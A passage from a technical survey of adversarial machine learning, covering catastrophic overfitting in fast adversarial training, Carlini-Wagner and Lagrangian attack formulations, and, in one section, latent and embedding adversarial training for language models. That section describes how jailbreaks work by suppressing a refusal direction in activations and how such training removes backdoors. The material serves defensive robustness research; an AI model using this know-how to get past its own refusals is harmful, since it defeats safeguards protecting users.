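3. Add α · sign(g) to η, where α is the step size.
4. Clip the result to between −ε and ε.

This attack still uses one gradient. Unlike the earlier random-start attack of Tramèr and colleagues, it uses noise that varies continuously, and the gradient step doesn't have to fit within the rest of the budget. Clipping shortens many of the steps. When α = ε, clipping leaves three quarters of the step on average, but only a quarter if the noise has already moved the pixel by 0.75ε in the gradient's direction.

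Random starts delay the problem but don't remove it. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi et al., 2022) found that training with random starts still collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 6/255 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed penalising the bending of the loss directly. Their method, GradAlign, rewards a high value of

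cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where ∇L is the input gradient of the loss, η is random noise within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The value is 1 when they point the same way. In the example with 2t − 10t², the gradient is 2 at t = 0 and −1 at t = 0.15, so the cosine between them is −1. FGSM at a budget of 0.2 doesn't detect anything wrong with this loss, but GradAlign penalises it heavily.

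GradAlign's penalty contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate through that gradient and takes about three times as long as with FGSM. GradAlign may also fail at larger perturbation budgets. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, and all three runs collapsed.

### Larger noise without clipping

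De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image before the attack begins, so the noise and the gradient step don't have to fit within the same budget. Their method, N-FGSM, draws the noise from a wider range than the random start does, usually −2ε to 2ε, and doesn't clip the result to the budget.

Without clipping, each pixel gets the full gradient step, and its total change can be as large as 3ε. When de Jorge and colleagues restored the clipping, robustness fell, and it fell further as the noise grew. Large noise uses up most of the allowed range, so the clipped perturbation is mostly noise. Even without clipping, small noise failed to prevent collapse in some settings.

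N-FGSM avoids collapse in cases where ordinary random starts don't, even though its perturbations are longer on average. This counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier argument that random starts help mainly by making perturbations shorter, which keeps the loss nearly linear over the distance they cover. After training with N-FGSM, the loss surface looks smooth in plots, much as it does with GradAlign, so the noise seems to have much the same effect as GradAlign's penalty without the extra computation.

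### Abnormal examples and a stricter loss

Some one-step perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it. In the example with 2t − 10t², this happens at a budget of 0.25, where FGSM's gain is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Researchers call the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* argues that training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. The thesis adds a penalty that suppresses them and reports that this prevents collapse.

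However, Pan reports that combining this penalty with N-FGSM on Tiny ImageNet gave a mean accuracy of 8.74% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. A spread that large suggests that some runs failed.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* leaves the attack alone and changes the loss that the weights minimise. Let z be the logits for the original input and z′ those for the perturbed one. The new loss is

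L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the logits. Cross-entropy at z′ can never exceed this value. Suppose that the logits are (1, 0), the first class is correct and the perturbation changes them to (0, 1). The three terms are 0.313, 0.538 and 0.5, which add up to 1.351, and the actual loss is 1.313. The last term penalises any change in the logits, including a change that happens to lower the loss. However, the bound covers only the perturbation that the attack found. It says nothing about worse perturbations that the attack missed.

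### Catastrophic overfitting as weight drift

Three papers from 2026 try to explain the collapse, each by examining something different. Pan examined the weights, saving both the current weights and a running average that favors recent values during FGSM training. While the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed between 44% and 46%.

Pan then interpolated linearly from the average weights to the current weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this path, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. On this account, the training loss doesn't drive the weights towards the collapsed state, but it doesn't push them back once they drift towards it either. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' argument that a robust network and a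 degenerate one can have equally low training loss.

The path may be less flat than it appears from the 7.5% change in loss, because Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, even an ideal network can't get the loss below about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. If the loss is around 2, a 7.5% change is 0.15, or about a sixth of the range from 1.44 to 2.30.

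Pan's remedy is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch, and to reset the weights to their average if accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. In healthy runs it never fell by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, but a threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

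The resets work with Pan's own training method, which adds two penalties to keep the logits for original and perturbed images close together. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them, although only one of the four needed a reset. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Resets fail for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. This weakens the theory, because the argument that averaging removes the drift assumes that the drift has no steady direction, and Pan concedes that this is untrue of plain FGSM, which is where the detailed measurements come from.

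### Catastrophic overfitting as reliance on triggers

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that someone trains into a model to be triggered by a particular pattern. They argue that one-step perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class and that the collapsed network relies on these patterns to recognise perturbed images. Their explanation is close to label leaking, but it accounts for the loss of robustness as well as the high FGSM accuracy.

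To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a penalty that pushed new perturbations away from it. They trained with random starts on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Without the penalty, the final network had 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. With it, the figures were 44.2% and 34.0%.

The penalty works, but it also makes the perturbations more varied, and that alone might prevent collapse whether or not there are triggers. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbation directions formed separate groups for the ten classes in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. This fits the theory less well, because strong class triggers should have kept the collapsed network's groups apart. Their response is that the triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation.

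They also found that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights, and they suspect these weights produce the response to the triggers. A penalty that grows steeply once a weight's magnitude is far above its layer's average kept all three of their runs stable, with a final accuracy of 36.2% under ten-step PGD. Ordinary L2 regularisation, which discourages all large weights, did not prevent the collapse.

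### Catastrophic overfitting as a step of the wrong size

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, look at the loss along the attack's direction. They took a collapsed network trained on perturbations of size 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. The network resists perturbations of some sizes but fails on smaller ones, which they call epsilon overfitting.

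Their method, SORA, estimates how far the attack should go. Let p be the signs of the gradient g at the starting point, and let g′ be the gradient after a step of size α. If the loss is quadratic along p, the best step size is

α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the example with 2t − 10t², the gradient is 2 at the start and −2 after a step of 0.2. The formula gives 0.2/(1 + 1) = 0.1, which is where the loss peaks. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the denominator is zero, so the attack takes the largest allowed step.

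The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass for the weight update produces it if continued to the input. It comes too late to use on the current batch, so SORA averages the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ over past batches and uses the average for the next one. SORA fixes the numerator at 0.02 and caps the step at 2ε. It then starts from random noise and moves each pixel value by a random step between zero and α*.

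The cosine between the same two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues found that it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD diverged. Pan similarly found that the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Both drops happen within an epoch, so a check once per epoch can easily miss them.

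SORA's advantage is greatest on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, while N-FGSM and the penalty on abnormal examples each reached 1.9%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet the methods were much closer, with SORA at 18.6%, N-FGSM at 15.5% and the penalty at 17.2%. The table shows the PathMNIST results when Teymourian and colleagues changed one part of SORA at a time.

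| Version | Unperturbed | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| Without random step sizes for each pixel value | 85.7% | 58.9% | 45.4% |
| With a clamped step size | 86.8% | 52.0% | 34.1% |
| Without the estimated best step size | 89.9% | 28.3% | 17.2% |

Most of the benefit here came from adjusting the overall step size. The random step sizes contributed only 0.2 points, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the variety of the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, SORA chose the largest allowed step for nearly all of training, so the curvature estimate had very little effect and the method was close to N-FGSM with random step sizes.

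### How the three explanations fit together

The three accounts are mostly compatible, because the weights could drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, producing a network with a curved loss surface that responds to patterns in the perturbations. The accounts differ on what starts this process. Teymourian and colleagues attribute it to a large step of fixed size, and Zhao and colleagues to the limited range of directions that one-step attacks produce. Pan explains why training fails to reverse the drift, but does not fully explain why the drift happens.

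The ImageNet experiment is hard to explain by step size alone, because Kurakin and colleagues gave each image a different budget and their network still failed against iterative attacks. However, they used the same budget for every pixel in an image and never tried to fit the step to the curvature of the loss.

SORA's account has the best practical support so far, because its step-size rule made a large difference on a dataset where other remedies failed. Pan's measurements are the most detailed record of the collapse. The trigger account has a successful remedy, but there are other plausible explanations for that success. None of the three papers includes the other two remedies in its main comparisons, so it isn't clear which would work best under the same conditions.

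### How close one-step training now comes

Older comparisons often didn't separate the effect of a better training method from that of a larger network or extra data. To control for this, Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 or a close variant with each method for 100 epochs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and no outside data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time |
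|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1,996 s |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |

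NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and perturbed images. LIET removes label information from training to address the problem that Kurakin and colleagues noticed in 2016.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. The size of the advantage depends on which row is the baseline, and the last row is the fair one because all the one-step methods use weight averaging. Compared with that row, LIET is 0.5 points behind on CIFAR-10, 0.3 behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 ahead on Tiny ImageNet, and it takes between a third and two fifths of the time. Pan's later method with resets reached 50.5%, 27.2% and 20.5% in about half the time of PGD training. Pan helped to develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

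LIET matches multi-step training on attacked images partly by giving up accuracy on unperturbed ones. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 50.5% for CIFAR-100, compared with 57.6% for PGD training, and 44.8% for Tiny ImageNet, compared with 48.1%.

The ranking of training methods can also depend on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method LIET beat multi-step training 56.0% to 54.2% under 50-step PGD, but multi-step training did better under AutoAttack.

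The table also doesn't show which runs collapsed. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the weights with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapsed halfway through is scored on its earlier weights. This is a sensible way to use one-step training, but it still requires a multi-step attack to choose the final network. The results also cover only small images and one perturbation budget. With a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the best one-step method that Zhao and colleagues tested had a final AutoAttack accuracy of about 22%.

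### Perturbing the embeddings and activations of language models

Language models take text as input, which can't change by small continuous amounts. An attacker can search for harmful prompts by swapping words or word fragments, but this takes many model evaluations per prompt and is too slow for most adversarial training. Perturbing the numbers inside the model is much faster because gradients are available there.

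*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request. A multi-step attack searches for a bounded perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the model is then trained to refuse despite it. One version also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. The resulting models, with two to seven billion parameters, resisted attacks that change the text itself, although the attacks used in training changed only the embeddings.

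*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), applies projected gradient steps to the activations in a model's hidden layers to try to elicit a specific unwanted response. They reported that training against this attack made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) than a method that trains on text attacks, and used far less computation. The training also helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

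In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoid searching for a perturbation. They take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusing. They found that many successful attacks work by suppressing this direction. During training, they remove it from the activations for some harmful requests and teach the model to refuse anyway. They compute the direction using only forward passes and update it occasionally, so a training step takes little more compute than an ordinary one.

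This substitute takes little compute because it assumes in advance what a successful attack does. A multi-step search can find other ways to cause a harmful answer, but it needs several extra passes per batch. The refusal direction also comes from the model being trained, so the warning from Tramèr and colleagues could apply here too. After training, removing that direction might no longer cause harmful answers, while other perturbations still do. A multi-step attack on the activations that isn't restricted to that direction would test this directly.

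## Lagrangian attacks, which move the constraint into the objective

Projection suits the fixed-budget problem, where the allowed set is a simple shape around the input. In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint is that the model misclassifies the attacked input. No formula gives the nearest misclassified point, which is what the attack is trying to find. Minimum-norm attacks have therefore mostly moved the constraint into the objective, where an ordinary optimiser can trade misclassification against distance.

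### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong class t and solved

minimise λ‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1.

The second term is the loss for class t, which is low when the model gives t a high probability. The attack uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, in a version that enforces the pixel range directly.

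If the weight λ on the distance is too large, the perturbation stays too short and the attack fails; if λ is too small, the attack succeeds with a longer perturbation than necessary. The attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, so the attack repeats the minimisation for a series of values. Szegedy and colleagues say they look for the smallest weight that succeeds, but their weight multiplies the distance, so the largest weight that succeeds gives the closest adversarial example.

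The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it is an approximation. It still found adversarial examples very close to the original for every sample tested. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it required too much computation for training on adversarial examples to be practical at the time.

Later papers often put the weight on the other term. Here, c always multiplies the misclassification loss f, and λ always multiplies the distance:

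minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), or minimise λ‖δ‖² + f(x + δ).

Dividing the first objective by c gives the second with λ = 1/c, so the two have the same solutions. Raising c has the same effect as lowering λ.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner kept this structure and changed nearly every part. They began with a requirement for f: it should be zero or negative exactly when the model predicts the target class. The constraint "the model predicts t" then becomes f(x + δ) ≤ 0, which has useful gradients. Their preferred choice is the margin loss on the logits,

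f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ ),

where the logits z are those at the attacked input x′. With κ = 0, the loss is the target's deficit against the highest other logit, and it stops falling once the target draws level. A positive κ asks the target to lead by κ, which gives a more confident error and a larger perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner used κ to make perturbations transfer. The transfer rate between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20.

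The table shows the mean L2 size of successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets, for four of the seven losses in their MNIST comparison.

| Loss | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Highest other probability minus the target's | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
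| Highest other logit minus the target's | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

The small sizes in the second row are misleading because they leave out the harder images on which the attack failed. The two losses based on probabilities failed far more often than cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses.

Some candidates also break the requirement for f. For instance, the model can predict a target class with a probability of 0.4, even though 0.5 minus 0.4 is positive.

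### Why logits work better

A fixed c works well only if the two terms stay in proportion throughout the run. Logits change almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial version, so the slope of the logit margin stays fairly constant. A probability hardly changes at first and then rises steeply. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the perturbation moving is therefore about a million times too large near the boundary, where the distance term has little effect. When they searched for c with the loss "0.5 minus the target's probability", the average value was 10⁶.

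They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit a targeted attack, because the derivative of −ln p_t with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to its maximum magnitude of 1 when p_t is tiny. It does fit an untargeted attack, where the loss for the correct class starts out almost flat. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that this loss can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. They add that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can dominate the distance term.

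Attacking the logits also defeated defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100 and removes the division afterwards. The average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and the cross-entropy gradient usually rounded to zero. Earlier attacks succeeded on as few as 0.5% of inputs, but the attack on the logits succeeded on all of them. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. However, for random targets the mean L2 size of the perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, and the second increase is not negligible.

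### Keeping pixels in range

L-BFGS has a version with built-in limits on each coordinate, but most optimisers don't. Carlini and Wagner replaced the attacked input with a function of a new variable u, which can take any value:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(u_i) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1. A value of u_i = 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, and u_i = 1 gives about 0.88. The full problem is then to minimise, over u,

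‖½(tanh(u) + 1) − x‖² + c · f(½(tanh(u) + 1)).

One drawback is that pixels near either limit change slowly with u. The derivative of a pixel p with respect to u is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for one at 0.99.

One alternative is to clip pixels after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Another is to clip inside the objective, but this leaves a zero gradient for any pixel past its limit, so the pixel can get stuck there. In the comparison, though, the choice mattered little when the objective used the logit margin. The mean perturbation size for random targets was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

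Carlini and Wagner minimised the objective with Adam, an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step using running averages of its past gradients. Ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, gave solutions of the same quality but took much longer. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also restart from random points no farther from the original input than the closest adversarial example found so far.

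### How c affects the result

The running example has a margin of 1 + w·δ with w = (3, −4), and the attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, 1 + w·δ).

The best direction is −w/‖w‖ = (−0.6, 0.8). A perturbation of length s in this direction has a margin of 1 − 5s, so the objective is s² + c(1 − 5s) until s reaches 0.2, and s² after that. The first expression is smallest at s = 2.5c. If c is below 0.08, this is less than 0.2 and the attack fails. At any larger c, the minimum is at s = 0.2, the smallest L2 perturbation that brings the margin to zero. (A small positive κ would turn this tie into an error.)

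Cross-entropy for the wrong class, ln(1 + exp(1 + w·δ)), behaves differently:

| c | Length with the margin loss | Length with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1, fails | 0.066, fails |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.120, fails |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.485 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling beyond the decision boundary, so a large c makes the perturbation longer than necessary in exchange for a more confident misclassification, and only one value of c gives a perturbation that just reaches the boundary. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the margin also falls, from about 0.73 at the original input to 0.5 at the boundary. The margin loss keeps a slope of 1 up to the boundary, so cross-entropy needs twice the c to get there. This changing slope is a mild form of the imbalance that affects probabilities, and it may be partly why cross-entropy did worse on MNIST.

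With the margin loss, the example has a sharp threshold in c and no penalty for exceeding it. But on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations.

The gradual rise in success comes from averaging over images with different thresholds. For a linear margin, the threshold is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the margin's gradient, or 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.08 in this example. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for each MNIST image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. They also found that adversarially trained networks often need a higher c, which would follow from the formula if such networks have more distant boundaries and smaller gradients.

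The larger perturbations above c = 1 must come from the optimiser. Increasing c raises the objective for every perturbation that fails and leaves it unchanged for every one that succeeds, so if the smallest successful perturbation is the best solution at one value of c, it is still the best at every higher value. A high c makes the optimiser's first steps follow the direction that lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance. That direction leads straight to the nearest boundary point in a linear classifier, but in a network it may lead to a more distant part of the boundary, where the optimiser can settle in a local minimum.

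Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that succeeds. A binary search keeps one value that failed and one that succeeded, tries a value between them, and replaces the one that gave the same result. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. Since a slightly higher c sometimes gives a smaller perturbation, the attack should store the best perturbation from the whole search.

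### Four methods that share a name

Papers use "Lagrangian" for at least four ways of setting the weight λ on the constraint term. These methods are easiest to compare on the fixed-budget problem. Let h(δ) = ‖δ‖² − ε², which is positive when the perturbation exceeds the budget ε, and let the attack minimise f(x + δ) + λh(δ).

**A fixed penalty** leaves λ unchanged and takes gradient steps

δ ← δ − α∇(f + λh).

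Since λε² is constant, its gradient is zero and the budget doesn't affect the run. In the running example, with f equal to the margin, the perturbation ends at a length of 2.5/λ, so an attacker with a budget of 0.25 has to know to set λ to 10.

**A search over penalties** repeats this run with different values of the weight λ. If the perturbation ends outside the budget, the next run uses a higher λ, and if it ends well inside, a lower one. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar case from model training, where a search for the weight that would set half of a network's parameters to zero took seven complete runs. They object that a weight has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the scales of both terms, while a limit such as ε lets the user specify the requirement directly.

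Their criticism applies to weighted sums, which penalize the constrained quantity even when it is within the limit, but not to terms that penalize only violations. The misclassification term in the Carlini-Wagner objective with κ = 0 penalizes only violations, because it is zero once the attack succeeds. This is why every c above the threshold has the same solution in the running example.

**A multiplier updated during the run** replaces the search with a second update after each step:

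λ ← max(0, λ + ηh(δ)).

This is gradient ascent on λ, since the derivative of λh with respect to λ is h. The weight rises while the perturbation is too large and falls while it is inside the budget. Setting η = 0 recovers the fixed penalty. The table shows the running example with ε = 0.25, α = 0.05 and η = 20, starting from δ = 0 and λ = 0 and updating λ before δ.

| Step | λ | Length of δ |
|---|---|---|
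| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 8.83 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 9.57 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 9.91 | 0.252 |

λ starts to rise only after the perturbation exceeds the budget, then approaches the correct value of 10 within a single run. With other step sizes, the perturbation's length can swing above and below the budget.

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) applies the idea to the minimum-norm problem. The attack raises the weight on misclassification while the model still classifies the input correctly and lowers it once the model misclassifies the input. It multiplies the weight rather than adding to it, which keeps the weight positive, and smooths it with a moving average. The gradient step on δ uses a smooth loss, ln(1 + exp(margin)), but the weight update uses the model's actual prediction. Because the two updates use different functions, standard Lagrangian theory guarantees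 less about the solution they reach.

**An augmented Lagrangian** replaces λh with a term that grows faster than linearly as the violation grows. A standard choice is

P(h) = (max(0, λ + ρh)² − λ²) / (2ρ),

where ρ is a second weight. The algorithm has two loops:

1. Minimise f + P(h) over δ, approximately, starting from the previous solution.
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + ρh(δ)).
3. If the violation has not shrunk enough, multiply ρ by a fixed factor.
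4. Repeat.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, give a more general update, in which the new multiplier is the slope of P at the current violation. Several functions can serve as P, provided that the slope is never negative and equals λ when h = 0. As ρ grows, the slope must also tend to infinity where the constraint fails and to zero where it holds. Each increase usually multiplies ρ by a factor between 2 and 100.

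In the running example with ρ = 100, the first three rounds end at lengths of about 0.363, 0.285 and 0.264, while λ rises from 0 to 6.9, then 8.8, then 9.5. Without the update to λ, every round would end at 0.363, and only a much larger ρ would bring the length close to 0.25. Updating λ avoids the need for very large penalties, which slow gradient methods down by making the objective steep in some directions and flat in others.

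Rony and colleagues found this standard version too slow for attacks, which typically run for only a few hundred iterations in total. It also needs a rule for when to stop each inner minimisation. Their attack, ALMA, merges the two loops by updating the perturbation and the multipliers at every step. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) does the same, but raises its penalty weights on a fixed schedule, without checking whether the violation has shrunk.

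A small change to the ordinary multiplier update has a similar effect. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, study the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + ηh_k + ω(h_k − h_{k−1})),

where h_k is the violation at step k. When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and keeps λ from overshooting. For equality constraints, they prove that this rule produces the same sequence of solutions as gradient steps on an augmented Lagrangian. For inequality constraints such as a budget, the two methods converge to the same set of points. The result assumes one gradient step for each multiplier update, so it doesn't carry over to the two-loop algorithm.

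### Norms that gradient descent handles badly

Squared L2 distance is smooth, but the L∞ norm depends only on the largest coordinate. If δ = (0.5, 0.49), a gradient step on the norm reduces only the first coordinate. The second can then grow until it is the largest, and descent alternates between reducing one and the other. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent got stuck this way. Their L∞ attack instead penalises the sum of max(0, δ_i − τ) over all coordinates, which reduces every change above τ at once. The limit τ starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

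Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it restores the pixel whose change contributed least and excludes that pixel from later runs. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example by changing only the remaining pixels.

Matyasko and Chau use proximal steps, which take a gradient step on the loss alone and then apply an exact formula to account for the norm. For L1, the formula shrinks every coordinate by the same amount, stopping at zero, just as the L1 projection does. That amount is λ times the step size in a proximal step, whereas in a projection it depends on the budget.

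For L∞, the proximal step clips the magnitudes of all coordinates at the same level, chosen so that the total amount removed equals λ times the step size. If that amount is 0.4, the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.2, −0.2, 0.1), which is also its projection onto the L∞ ball of radius 0.2.

### Counting gradient computations

Let T be the number of gradient steps in one run.

| Method | When the weight changes | Gradient computations |
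|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | never | T |
| Search over S penalties | between runs | S × T |
| Updated multiplier | after every step | T |
| Augmented Lagrangian, R rounds | after each inner minimisation | R × T |

The multiplier update is almost free, because the violation h is already available from the step on δ and needs no extra backward pass.

Searching for a suitable c takes many gradient computations. When Carlini and Wagner compared their seven losses, they used 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 gradients per attack. Rony and colleagues tested a version in 2018 with nine values of c, for a maximum of 90,000 gradients. Stopping runs early when they no longer made progress reduced the average to 54,007 on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Matyasko and Chau set their attack to 500 steps per run.

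Many of the 10,000 steps are a precaution. Carlini and Wagner report that in 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

### When a run ends outside the budget

PGD's perturbation is within the budget ε after every step, but a Lagrangian attack's may not be. A fixed penalty doesn't depend on ε, and an updated multiplier increases only after the perturbation has exceeded the budget. In the example above, the length is still 0.252 after ten steps, slightly over the budget of 0.25.

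One remedy is to check the perturbation at every step and store the best one that meets the constraint. Matyasko and Chau do this for the minimum-norm problem, where a run can end on the wrong side of the decision boundary. They return the smallest perturbation that fooled the model at any step.

Another option is to project the final perturbation onto the budget and test the model again. Scaling the length from 0.252 to 0.25 changes the margin from −0.26 to −0.25, so the attack still succeeds. The second test is necessary because a larger correction can undo the attack. The smallest L2 perturbation in the running example is (−0.12, 0.16), with a length of 0.2. At a budget of 0.15, projection shortens it to (−0.09, 0.12), where the margin is 0.25 and the model classifies the input correctly again.

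Adversarial training can use a projected perturbation even if it doesn't cause an error. Rony and colleagues trained on minimum-norm perturbations in their 2018 paper and projected any that were too long onto an L2 budget of 2.4 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10. In an evaluation, a projected perturbation counts as a successful attack at the given budget only if the model still misclassifies the result.

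## When the Lagrangian and the constrained problem have the same solution

A projected attack needs a budget ε, and a Lagrangian attack needs a weight λ on the size of the perturbation. The two would be interchangeable if every ε had a matching λ. Let G(δ) be the gain in loss from a perturbation δ. The fixed-budget problem and its penalised version are then

maximise G(δ) subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ ε², and maximise G(δ) − λ‖δ‖².

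If δ* solves the penalised problem for some positive λ, then for any network it also solves the constrained problem with budget ε = ‖δ*‖. A perturbation no larger than δ* has no larger a penalty, so if it had a higher gain, it would beat δ* in the penalised problem, but δ* is optimal there.

Going from ε to λ is harder and normally relies on three premises:

- The gain is a concave function of δ, which means that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points.
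- The allowed set is convex. This is true of L1, L2 and L∞ budgets and of the pixel range, but not of L0 budgets.
- The penalised problem has only one solution at the λ in question.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that, under the first two premises and some regularity conditions, there is a λ for which the constrained solution is also a solution of the penalised problem. Without the third premise, the penalised problem may have other solutions, and an optimiser may return one of those.

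### The optimality conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what a constrained solution looks like. For an L2 budget, δ and λ satisfy them when all of the following hold:

- The perturbation is within the budget, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- The weight λ is not negative.
- The gradient of G at δ equals 2λδ. If λ is positive, the gradient points directly away from the original input, so only a larger perturbation could raise the loss further, at least to first order.
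- Either λ is zero or ‖δ‖ equals ε. A budget that doesn't restrict the attack has no weight.

In the running example, let the loss be the negative of the margin, so the gradient of G is (−3, 4) everywhere. The third condition then gives δ the length 2.5/λ found in the previous section. For a budget of 0.1, λ is 25 and δ is (−0.06, 0.08). This δ is the only solution of the penalised problem with λ = 25, because the squared penalty curves the objective downwards in every direction.

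Replacing ‖δ‖² with ‖δ‖ leaves the allowed set unchanged, but the Lagrangian and the constrained problem no longer have the same solution. A perturbation of length s in the best direction now scores 5s − λs. The best length is zero if λ is above 5, and the score grows without limit if λ is below 5. At exactly 5, the KKT conditions hold for the correct perturbation, but every other length in that direction scores the same, so no λ singles out a length of 0.1. The pixel range would limit the length, but only at 0.625 or more, so the solution jumps from zero to at least 0.625 as λ falls below 5.

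This failure occurs only when the gain is linear in the length. Projection avoids it because projection depends only on the allowed set, not on the formula used to describe that set.

### The duality gap

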